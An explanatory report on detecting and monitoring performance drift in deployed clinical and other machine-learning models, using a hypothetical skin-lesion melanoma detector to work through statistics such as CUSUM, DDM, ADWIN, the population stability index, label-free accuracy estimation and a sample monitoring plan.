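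The alert counts fit this explanation but don't prove it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. If the only change had been fewer patients without alerts, the share would have risen to just 14%, but the number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The hospital still had a good reason to act, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts, and a response designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with COVID-19.

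Drift can also be slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. It missed about one more case and raised about seven more false alarms per 100 patients in 2017 to 2019 than in the earlier period.

Seasonal drift is temporary but recurs. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that the errors of some models that predicted flight delays and patients' waiting times followed a yearly cycle, although the original data showed no sign of one. Skin-lesion software might be used on more tanned skin every summer, so a company that compared only July with January could mistake a seasonal change for lasting drift.

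### Faults that look like drift

Sometimes the fault lies in the data pipeline, the software that carries information to the model, and the patients haven't changed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms in its radiology practice. Weekly runs of one algorithm, which maps nerve fibres in MRI scans, fell to zero because someone had changed the text description of the scans and the routing rules no longer recognised them. Another algorithm, which outlines the prostate, stopped receiving scans after a change in the technical architecture.

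A partial fault is harder to notice than a count of zero. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a medical records system can change how it defines a variable. An update might also leave the patient's age blank in every record sent to the skin-lesion software. In the stress test described earlier, deleting the age lowered specificity from 80% to 66% and barely changed sensitivity. If 1% of patients have melanoma, that change would raise the share of patients flagged from 21% to 35%. A doctor might attribute the increase to a rise in skin cancer, or an engineer to an outdated model. Repairing the connection between the records system and the software would solve the problem, whereas retraining the model on records without ages would leave the fault in place.

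### Drift, performance and changes to the model

People use "model drift" to mean a change in the data, a fall in performance or sometimes a change in the model itself. Each can occur without the others.

Data can drift without much harm. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined intensive care records from 2010 to 2020 in Silesia, Poland. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between eras. A model tested on later patients still ranked them by risk as well as before, because the changes partly offset one another. It overestimated the risk of death, but adjusting the baseline risk would correct that.

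The size of a change in procedure is also a poor guide to its effect. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, without any detectable shift in the data. At another hospital, the data shifted detectably when the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12.

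The model can change while the patients stay the same, for instance when a provider installs an update. The declared accuracy then applies to a version the clinic no longer uses.

A fixed model's true performance depends only on P(X,Y), so it can't fall if P(X,Y) stays the same, but its measured performance can. For example, if a practice begins to follow up patients whom nobody referred, it will find melanomas that the software has been missing, and the measured sensitivity will drop. True performance can also fall without any visible change in the inputs, which is more dangerous.

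### Two worlds with identical inputs

In a hypothetical example, software uses photographs and records to check 10,000 patients for melanoma and flags 1,080 of them. Of the 100 patients who have melanoma, it flags 90, so its sensitivity is 90%. If pathologists revised their criteria for melanoma, the software would still flag the same 1,080 people, because their photographs and records would be the same. The number with melanoma might still be 100, but if only 45 of them were among those flagged, the software's sensitivity would be 45%.

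A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs receives identical data in both worlds, so it must give the same estimate of sensitivity for both and be wrong about at least one. More patients or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because only the labels differ. If doctors biopsied every flagged lesion, they would find 90 melanomas in one world and 45 in the other.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the old P(X,Y) and the new P(X) is enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible new P(Y|X). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise finds that labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs do not restrict the new P(Y|X).

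Different assumptions can therefore give different answers from the same data. Suppose that the test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity used to flag 10.8% of people and now flags 14%. If the cause is label shift, prevalence has risen to

(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%,

and precision is 32.1%. But the cause could also be covariate shift that leaves the risk unchanged within the flagged group and within the unflagged group. Precision is then still 8.3%, and prevalence is only about 1.3%. Nobody can tell from the flags alone which is true.

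Each method of estimating performance without new labels needs something to stay fixed:

| Method | Assumption it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight old labelled cases to match the new inputs | P(Y\|X) is unchanged, and the old data cover every kind of new input | The criteria for a diagnosis change, or a new camera produces unfamiliar images |
| Estimate the new prevalence from the outputs, then reweight old cases by label | P(X\|Y) is unchanged | Patients come in at an earlier stage of disease |
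| Average the model's own confidence | The model is calibrated on the new data | The model becomes overconfident |
| Count cases above a confidence threshold set on old data | The threshold still separates the right share of cases | Errors become more common at high confidence |
| Predict accuracy from how far the new data differ from the old | The relation found in earlier labelled shifts still holds | The new shift is of a different kind |

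Garg and colleagues proposed estimating accuracy by counting the cases above a confidence threshold. In their experiments, the estimates were two to four times as precise as those of earlier methods, but they acknowledge that the method must fail on some shifts. Some methods allow inputs and labels to shift together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) shows that performance can be estimated in this case if only the labels and a few features shift.

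An assumption of this kind is a claim about medicine, so a provider has to defend it on medical grounds. The provider of the skin-lesion software can fairly safely assume that melanomas will look much the same next year, as long as the cameras and the stage at which patients come in stay the same. But in April 2020, no hospital could safely assume that a fever pointed to the same likely diagnoses as in January, because COVID-19 had spread.

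### How often models degrade

In the most quoted result, Vela and colleagues found that performance degraded over time in 91% of cases. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 combinations. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it some time later, and divided the model's later mean squared error by its error at the time of training. Some models worsened gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network broke down while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

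The 91% figure comes from datasets covering 11 share prices, delays at 15 airports, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the weather in Basel, so it doesn't estimate how many high-risk systems will degrade. All the models predicted quantities rather than making diagnoses. The choice of tasks probably affected the figure too. Models built from decision trees, two of the four types, can't predict a share price far above those in their training data, so their errors tend to grow in a rising market. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls degradation a potential risk, not an inevitability, and warns against applying the figure to pathology tools.

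Vela and colleagues present AI "ageing" as a separate phenomenon that data drift can't fully explain. They are right that visible drift is a poor predictor of failure. But a fixed model's expected error can change only if P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, changes. If a model gets worse on data that looks stable, that distribution has probably changed in a way their plots didn't show.

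A real fall in accuracy can occur because the data became harder, even if the model isn't out of date. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues that the usual measures can't distinguish this from a model's failure to adapt. For example, if patients start coming in with earlier and less obvious melanomas, even a newly trained model may do worse than the old one did at release.

Results in newer studies range from no steady decline to complete failure. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of computer load in 16 time series and did not find gradual degradation in all of them. Some errors rose suddenly, and some later fell again. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier predicted which questions would attract attention on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Within 52 weeks, its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than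 guessing.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared many kinds of model on the same data. On American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, models that classified the sitter's sex lost 7 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on later years. Most models that sorted scientific papers by subject lost only about three points of AUROC.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that are most accurate at the time of training often degrade fastest. On the portraits, one of the best networks lost 13.9 points from about 92.8% accuracy, while the simplest lost 7.1 points from 69.3%. But guessing gives 50%, and the simplest network lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 32% for the better one. The better network also remained far more accurate on average in later years. A smaller fall in points is therefore not enough reason for a company to choose a weaker model.

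Evidence from clinical systems in use is scarcer. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which the organisation changed neither the models nor their decision thresholds. The ideal calibration slope in the table is 1. A lower value means the predictions are too extreme, with high predicted risks too high and low ones too low.

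| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC after month 6 | Slope at validation | Slope in first 6 months | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

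In the first two systems, calibration worsened within six months while AUROC fell by only 0.01, so a hospital that tracked AUROC alone would have noticed the problem late. Missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in all four systems, but changes in patient demographics had no clear association with it in any of them. In the two hospital systems, the missing inputs were often recent vital signs or laboratory results that hadn't arrived when the model ran.

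This association doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline. Doctors' responses to the predictions may also have contributed, since timely treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Four systems at one organisation are too few to estimate how common degradation is. Kopanitsa also excluded any system that the organisation had retrained or adjusted, so the results apply only to systems left unchanged.

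## How drift is detected over time

A company can find out whether its skin-lesion software is getting worse by monitoring it after release. It first chooses a reference period in which it knew how well the software worked, such as a few months of silent testing. At regular intervals it calculates a statistic, such as the share of melanomas the software missed that month. An alarm rule sets how far the statistic may move from its value in the reference period. After an alarm, someone investigates whether the cause is a broken data feed, a change in the patients or chance.

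A poorly chosen statistic can cause monitoring to miss drift. For example, a statistic that pools all clinics may hide a fault at one of them. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated drift across several hospitals and found that monitoring each site separately improved detection scores by 1.4% to 10.3% over central monitoring.

The company can track errors directly if it has labels. Otherwise, it can track only the model's inputs and outputs, which may look the same whether sensitivity is 90% or 45%.

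### False alarms add up

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If a company runs one such test a week on new patients each time, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%.

A provider that tests one input for drift every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year if the input's distribution doesn't change. If it tests 14 independent inputs every week, it has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in the first week.

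The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, as with subgroups. With this Bonferroni correction, each weekly test uses a significance level of about 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%. But a real change must then be larger, or last longer, before the company notices it.

Engineers learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Too many false alarms can also damage a model that retrains itself after every alarm, as *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) found in nearly all its experiments.

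### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart compares each period with fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the reference value. Suppose the software assesses 50 melanomas a month across all its clinics and normally misses 8% of them. The standard deviation of the monthly miss rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 50), or 3.8 percentage points, so the upper limit is 19.5%, and the chart raises an alarm if the software misses ten or more melanomas. If sensitivity falls from 92% to 85%, the chart raises an alarm in only about one month in five.

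A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that a control chart ignores. If S_t is the miss rate in month t, μ₀ its reference value and κ an allowance for ordinary variation, then

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + S_t − μ₀ − κ),

with an alarm when C_t reaches a limit h. Let κ be 4 percentage points and h be 10.

| Month | Melanomas missed | Miss rate | CUSUM | Control chart alarm | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
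| 1 | 4 of 50 | 8% | 0 | No | No |
| 2 | 7 of 50 | 14% | 2 | No | No |
| 3 | 8 of 50 | 16% | 6 | No | No |
| 4 | 6 of 50 | 12% | 6 | No | No |
| 5 | 9 of 50 | 18% | 12 | No | Yes |

No single month is bad enough to trigger the control chart, but the CUSUM raises an alarm in month 5. With these settings, the CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the control chart (about one every 21 years on average, compared with one every 15) and detects a fall to 85% sooner (in 3.7 months, compared with 4.8). *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends CUSUM for small, gradual changes for this reason. A control chart can detect a sudden collapse just as fast.

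A company has to report both the average time between false alarms and the average detection delay, because changing the alarm threshold h can improve one at the expense of the other.

### The Drift Detection Method and ADWIN

Computer scientists have developed similar methods for data that arrive one case at a time. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks the share of wrong answers p_i after i cases and its standard deviation s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It remembers the values at the point where p_i + s_i was lowest, and signals drift when

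p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min.

A lower limit, with 2 in place of 3, gives a warning.

Because DDM averages the error rate over every case since its last reset, it detects drift more slowly after a long run of good performance. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 1,000 cases, DDM needs about 240 more cases to signal drift, compared with about 640 if the jump comes after 10,000 cases.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old data. It keeps a window of n recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

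ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ limits the chance of a false alarm. With 500 cases in each part and δ at 5%, the error rates have to differ by 15 percentage points. With 5,000 in each part, 5.2 points are enough. Software packages usually apply a tighter formula when errors are rare, but small changes still take thousands of cases to detect.

Both methods usually track the overall error rate, which hides missed melanomas just as statistical accuracy does. If 1% of patients have melanoma, a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 60% raises the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points. To detect that fall, the company would have to run the method on melanomas alone, and at 50 a month, it would take 20 months to collect 1,000 cases.

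### Tests that stay valid at every look

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a single check of a fixed-size sample. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated recalculating such a bound after every new case, with a permitted error rate of 10%. The false-alarm rate stayed within that limit when they checked each sample once, but quickly rose above it under continuous monitoring.

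They use a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. Let R be the software's average loss, such as its error rate. From labelled reference data, the company calculates an upper bound U on the old loss. After each new label it updates a lower bound L_t on the current loss, and it raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε_tol,

where ε_tol is the deterioration it is willing to tolerate. If U fails with probability at most δ_S, and L_t fails at any time with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The company can look every hour for ten years without breaking this guarantee.

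The test also doesn't raise an alarm for harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it altered ones in batches of 50, tolerating a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. Moving the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm, but blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them did not. People would probably find the shifted digits easier to read than the blurred or marked ones. When the loss rises, the test detects larger increases sooner, according to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023).

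When performance may vary over time, the test tracks the average loss since monitoring began, so good early results can delay the detection of a later decline. Suppose the software works normally for two years, then its error rate rises by ten percentage points, and the tolerance is a rise of five. The running average reaches the tolerance only after another two years.

The company can avoid this by starting a new test every week and acting on the first one that raises an alarm. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ weeks before a false alarm. With δ at 5%, that is only 20 weeks, no better than ordinary weekly tests. Guaranteeing an average of ten years requires a δ of about 0.2%.

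### The population stability index

Lenders often monitor their applicants with the population stability index (PSI), which needs no labels. It sorts cases into groups and compares the old share q_j of each group with the new share P_j:

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j).

Suppose three phone models took 50%, 30% and 20% of the photographs in the reference period and now take 40%, 30% and 30%. Then

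PSI = (−0.10) × ln(0.8) + 0 + 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063.

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces these thresholds to Lewis, who wrote a textbook on credit scoring in the 1990s. They don't correspond to a fixed rate of false alarms, because the PSI expected by chance depends on the numbers of cases and groups. If a company sorts 100 new patients from an unchanged population into ten groups, the PSI averages roughly 0.09 by chance. With 10,000 patients, chance could not plausibly explain a PSI of 0.063, yet that value is still below the 0.1 threshold.

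The PSI cutoffs are also unrelated to harm. If the software finds 95% of melanomas with the first two phones and 60% with the third, the rise in the third phone's share from 20% to 30% lowers overall sensitivity from 88% to 84.5%, below the company's threshold of 85%, without triggering an alert. If the software works equally well with all three phones, a change in their shares to 20%, 30% and 50% does no harm but gives a PSI of 0.55. A new phone model, which the company would most want to know about, makes the PSI infinite because its old share was zero.

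In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms by drawing daily batches from an unchanged dataset of 14 personal characteristics for 30 days. With an alert threshold of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) triggered an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, 29 days with 100, about 12 with 150 and fewer than two with 200. It triggered none with batches of 300 or more. A small medical practice would therefore get a false alert almost every day.

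### Comparing old data with new

Two-sample tests ask how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of cases with a value of at most x. In Singh's experiment, it raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. It also detected a strong shift in age on up to 90% of days. A kernel-based test, maximum mean discrepancy, detected almost none of the shifts at its default settings.

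Singh's false-alarm counts warrant some caution. A single test run daily at the 5% level should raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, so Singh's tests were probably stricter than their nominal level. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it.

Photographs consist of thousands of numbers, too many to test one by one for drift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, got the best results by passing images through a trained classifier and applying two-sample tests to its much smaller set of outputs.

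The company can also train a second classifier to tell old photographs from new ones. If its AUROC stays near 0.5, the classifier can't distinguish them. If it can, the company can ask a dermatologist whether the software correctly handles the photographs that the classifier most confidently labels as new. Rabanser and colleagues found such classifiers useful for judging whether a shift is harmful.

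### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A company can also estimate accuracy from the share of cases above a confidence threshold, as Garg and colleagues proposed. If the software was right in 90% of old cases, and its confidence was above 0.8 in the same percentage of old cases, the threshold is 0.8. If only 84% of new cases exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

For melanoma, the company needs to know the model's sensitivity, and estimates of it can be far off. In one test on altered everyday images, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an average error of 17.1 percentage points for these estimates. Using a separate cut-off for each class reduced the error to 8.5 points, which is still more than the seven-point drop in sensitivity the company can accept.

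*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that, for radar systems, methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate performance after a shift, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Several of the assumptions behind such estimates can also fail at once, because population changes and data faults can occur together, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes.

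### Comparisons of detectors that use labels

Researchers rarely know when real data drifted, so they insert changes themselves. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift. They then introduced one change at a random point, repeating this 50 times for each type of change. They ranked 14 detectors by a score that combines missed changes and false alarms. The table gives average ranks for sudden changes, where 1 is best.

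| Detector | What it tracks | Inputs rearranged | Labels of one class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | Errors | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| CUSUM | Errors | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| DDM | Errors | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs only | 1.0 | 13.1 |

ABCD(X) was the best detector when the inputs changed and among the worst when only the labels changed, which is expected because it never receives labels. Nearly all the detectors did worse on gradual changes. Cerqueira and colleagues assumed that every label arrives immediately, which favours detectors that track errors.

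CUSUM's poor ranks don't mean that a hospital should avoid it. The benchmark tested it on individual answers from a model that kept learning, while the skin-lesion company would apply it to monthly results from a fixed model.

Results also depend heavily on the model being monitored. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran DDM on the same artificial data with different learning algorithms. DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with one algorithm and only 1,408 with another. In their main comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM was slower and raised fewer false alarms.

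Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found the opposite for DDM, which at its default settings raised false alarms in 80% of runs on unchanging data. A provider therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own software rather than take it from a benchmark.

Oda's own method also identifies the type of change. It trains one classifier to tell old cases from new by their inputs, and another by their inputs and labels together. If the second classifier does better, P(Y|X) has changed. In 40 runs, the method raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified every type correctly, with delays of 500 to 1,650 cases. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one of the artificial datasets. These datasets were simple, though, and with only 40 runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%.

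### Detectable change and harmful change

A label-free monitor is useful only if it responds more to harmful changes than to harmless ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called D3M, which generates many plausible variants of a model's last layer and measures how strongly they disagree with the model on new cases. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement exceeds what was normal on old data.

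They compared eight methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, allowing each method a 10% false-alarm rate. The table shows how often five of the methods detected the shift from 50 unlabelled cases.

| Method | Heart disease, new hospital | Everyday photographs, new collection | Tumour tissue, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier separating old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
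| Kernel two-sample test | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M (disagreement) | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the everyday photographs, two of the methods detected the harmful shift less often than the 10% false alarm rate they were allowed, so they were useless there. The disagreement methods did far better, although D3M's results on heart disease varied widely between runs.

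Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a harmless change in the data. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict deaths among hospital patients, then tracked it in half-year steps. The patients changed but the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods.

A monitor can detect a change in the data that has no effect on a model's outputs. A network typically converts an image into a list of features h and calculates its outputs as z = Wh + b, so a change δ in the features leaves every output the same if Wδ = 0. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made six such changes in an experiment with chest X-rays, reported in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. A monitor that tracked the outputs never raised an alarm. One that tracked the features raised an alarm every time, correctly detecting that the data had changed, although the changes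 were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Badea and colleagues then altered X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. Across two models, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The team also tried to predict how much the alterations harmed performance, measured by the rise in the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes). Predictions based on the average shift in the predicted probabilities had an error of 0.007, half the error from assuming average harm. But the same signal predicted the loss of AUROC less accurately than assuming the average loss did.

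The researchers kept the two models even though both performed below the minimum quality set in advance. Two other models met that minimum and gave a similar result. A company still can't assume that a signal validated on the Brier score will protect sensitivity at its decision threshold.

Detecting drift in a model's inputs can be useful even when the drift proves harmless. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, detected a shift in a laboratory value that feeds its model of hospitalisation risk. Its staff reran the model with and without a correction to measure the effect, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which notes that the same drift in a more important input could have affected the final scores. Performance figures alone might not have revealed the drift. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that performance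 was a poor proxy for input drift in X-ray data from the emergence of COVID-19.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Late labels delay detection. When Oda held back the labels by 1,000 cases, detecting a change in P(Y|X) took 2,300 cases instead of 1,300. With a delay of 2,000 cases, it took 3,300. If the software misses a melanoma, the patient may not be diagnosed until a year later, so a sensitivity monitor that relies on such diagnoses can't detect a new fault before then.

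Some labels are never collected because the decision determines which cases get one. A lender learns whether the applicants it accepts repay, but not whether those it refuses would have. Suppose it accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of them default. Its model predicts that 30% of the other 400 would have defaulted. If the true figure has fallen to 10%, the lender is turning away many good customers, but its records don't show the change.

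*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where judges see whether defendants reoffend only if they are released, and explains why learning only from accepted cases is misleading. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) adds that a shift that looks harmless among labelled people can hide a serious decline in groups whose labels are systematically missing.

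The remedy is to label some of the unlabelled cases at random, with known probabilities. If case i had a probability π_i of being labelled, the company counts it 1/π_i times. Suppose the software flags 1,080 of 10,000 patients and doctors find 90 melanomas among them. A dermatologist also examines a random tenth of the 8,920 unflagged patients and finds one melanoma, which counts as ten. The estimated sensitivity is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. If the dermatologist had found two, the estimate would be 82%, and with none it would be 100%. The method is unbiased but very imprecise when missed cases are rare.

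A lender can check its model by accepting a few applicants at random and absorbing any losses, but a court can hardly release defendants at random to check a risk score.

### Correct warnings that look wrong

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop septic shock under ordinary care. If doctors treat them early and prevent half of the cases, only 20 develop it. The measured precision falls from 40% to 20%, although the model identifies patients at risk as accurately as before. A hospital that judged the model on this figure might switch it off, even though precision fell because the warnings led to effective treatment.

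*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same bias in a model that predicts hospital readmission. Clinicians who trust the model arrange follow-up appointments for the patients with the highest predicted risk, so standard measures such as AUROC reflect the effect of those appointments as well as the model's performance.

One solution is to monitor only patients who received ordinary care, and to compare predicted with actual risk among those with similar characteristics. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, such comparisons don't depend on how often doctors intervene. Roughly, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment must not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. This assumption can fail because doctors often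 treat a patient based on signs of illness that the record doesn't capture.

Skin-lesion software mostly avoids this problem, because a biopsy doesn't change whether the lesion was a melanoma.

### Small groups

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that average performance can hide a decline in some groups of patients. If 5% of melanoma patients have dark skin and sensitivity among them falls from 90% to 60%, overall sensitivity drops by only 1.5 points. The company therefore has to track the group separately, but at 50 melanomas a month, only two or three will be in patients with dark skin. If the software finds six or fewer of the first ten, which takes about four months to collect, the company has good reason to investigate, because that would happen only 1.3% of the time at 90% sensitivity. However, this check would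 detect a true fall to 60% only 62% of the time.

*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, applies a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to the gap in error rates between patients with and without commercial insurance, in windows of 1,200 patients. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies a CUSUM to sensitivity and reports few false alarms and short detection delays. Both papers simulated the decline in performance.

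Monitoring every group separately increases false alarms. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) instead starts with a single test of whether performance has declined unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup. It looks for the variables that explain the decline only if the test finds such a subgroup.

### Language models

Suppose the company adds a large language model that drafts the referral letter. Many different letters would be acceptable, so there is no single correct letter to compare a draft with. The company can still check yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the letter names the correct side of the body and mentions every medicine in the record. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes writing such requirements as "production contracts" and testing each update against them before adopting it.

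The model may also change without notice if the company rents it from another provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. It tracked the probabilities each model gave to a single piece of text, an inexpensive method that reveals small changes. It found 37 suspected changes in 29 services, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. The method can't show whether a change made the letters worse.

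To detect a change in the model's behaviour, the company can send it the same 200 test records every week and count how many checks give a different result. The company first has to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this kind of variation by repeating identical prompts 20 or 30 times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an older study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which repeated answers from the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At 7%, the company should expect about 14 differences in 200 records, and chance could easily raise that to 20 but not to 30.

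A fixed set of records can't reveal that doctors have started using the model for different patients, so the company also needs a random sample of real letters. A second language model can grade them cheaply, but it makes mistakes and may change too, so people have to grade some of the same letters.

### A monitoring plan

Cheap, fallible labels can be combined with a few reliable ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label most cases and use a small random sample with true labels to correct its bias. In the simplest version,

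estimated error rate = A + (B − C).

A is the software's error rate on the unlabelled cases, as estimated by the second model. B is its true error rate on the labelled sample, and C is the second model's estimate of B. The final estimate is A + B − C, so if A is 6%, B is 8% and C is 5%, it is 9%. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, but a poor model makes it less precise. Zhang and colleagues then apply the same kind of alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

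One test of monitoring with both labelled and unlabelled data used images that grew steadily noisier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only labelled images did so at about step 800, while one using only unlabelled images raised none during the test. In another test, a language model began to receive harder questions. Its error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the combined and labelled-only monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. The gain over labelled data alone is modest, and the experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25% by default. The questions had known answers, so the result may not hold for free text such as letters.

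A plan for detecting drift in the skin-lesion software could have three parts. The numbers here are invented. They assume 5,000 patients a month across 40 practices, 50 of whom have melanoma, and software that normally has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80%.

| Check | Data | Alarm rule | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, at each practice | Share flagged, average score, rejected photographs, missing ages, phone models | Each test at the 0.1% level | Broken data feeds, new cameras, new kinds of patient |
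| Monthly | Dermatologist examines 400 random unflagged patients | Three or more melanomas | Large falls in sensitivity that inputs don't reveal |
| Monthly, one year in arrears | Cancer registry records for all patients | CUSUM on the miss rate | Smaller falls in sensitivity |

The weekly checks amount to 200 tests, each run at the 0.1% significance level. This produces fewer than one false alarm a month, which a small team can investigate, whereas the 5% level would produce ten a week. After an alarm, staff first check the data feed. They then have a dermatologist label extra cases from the practice that triggered it, because the alarm itself is not evidence that the software has become worse.

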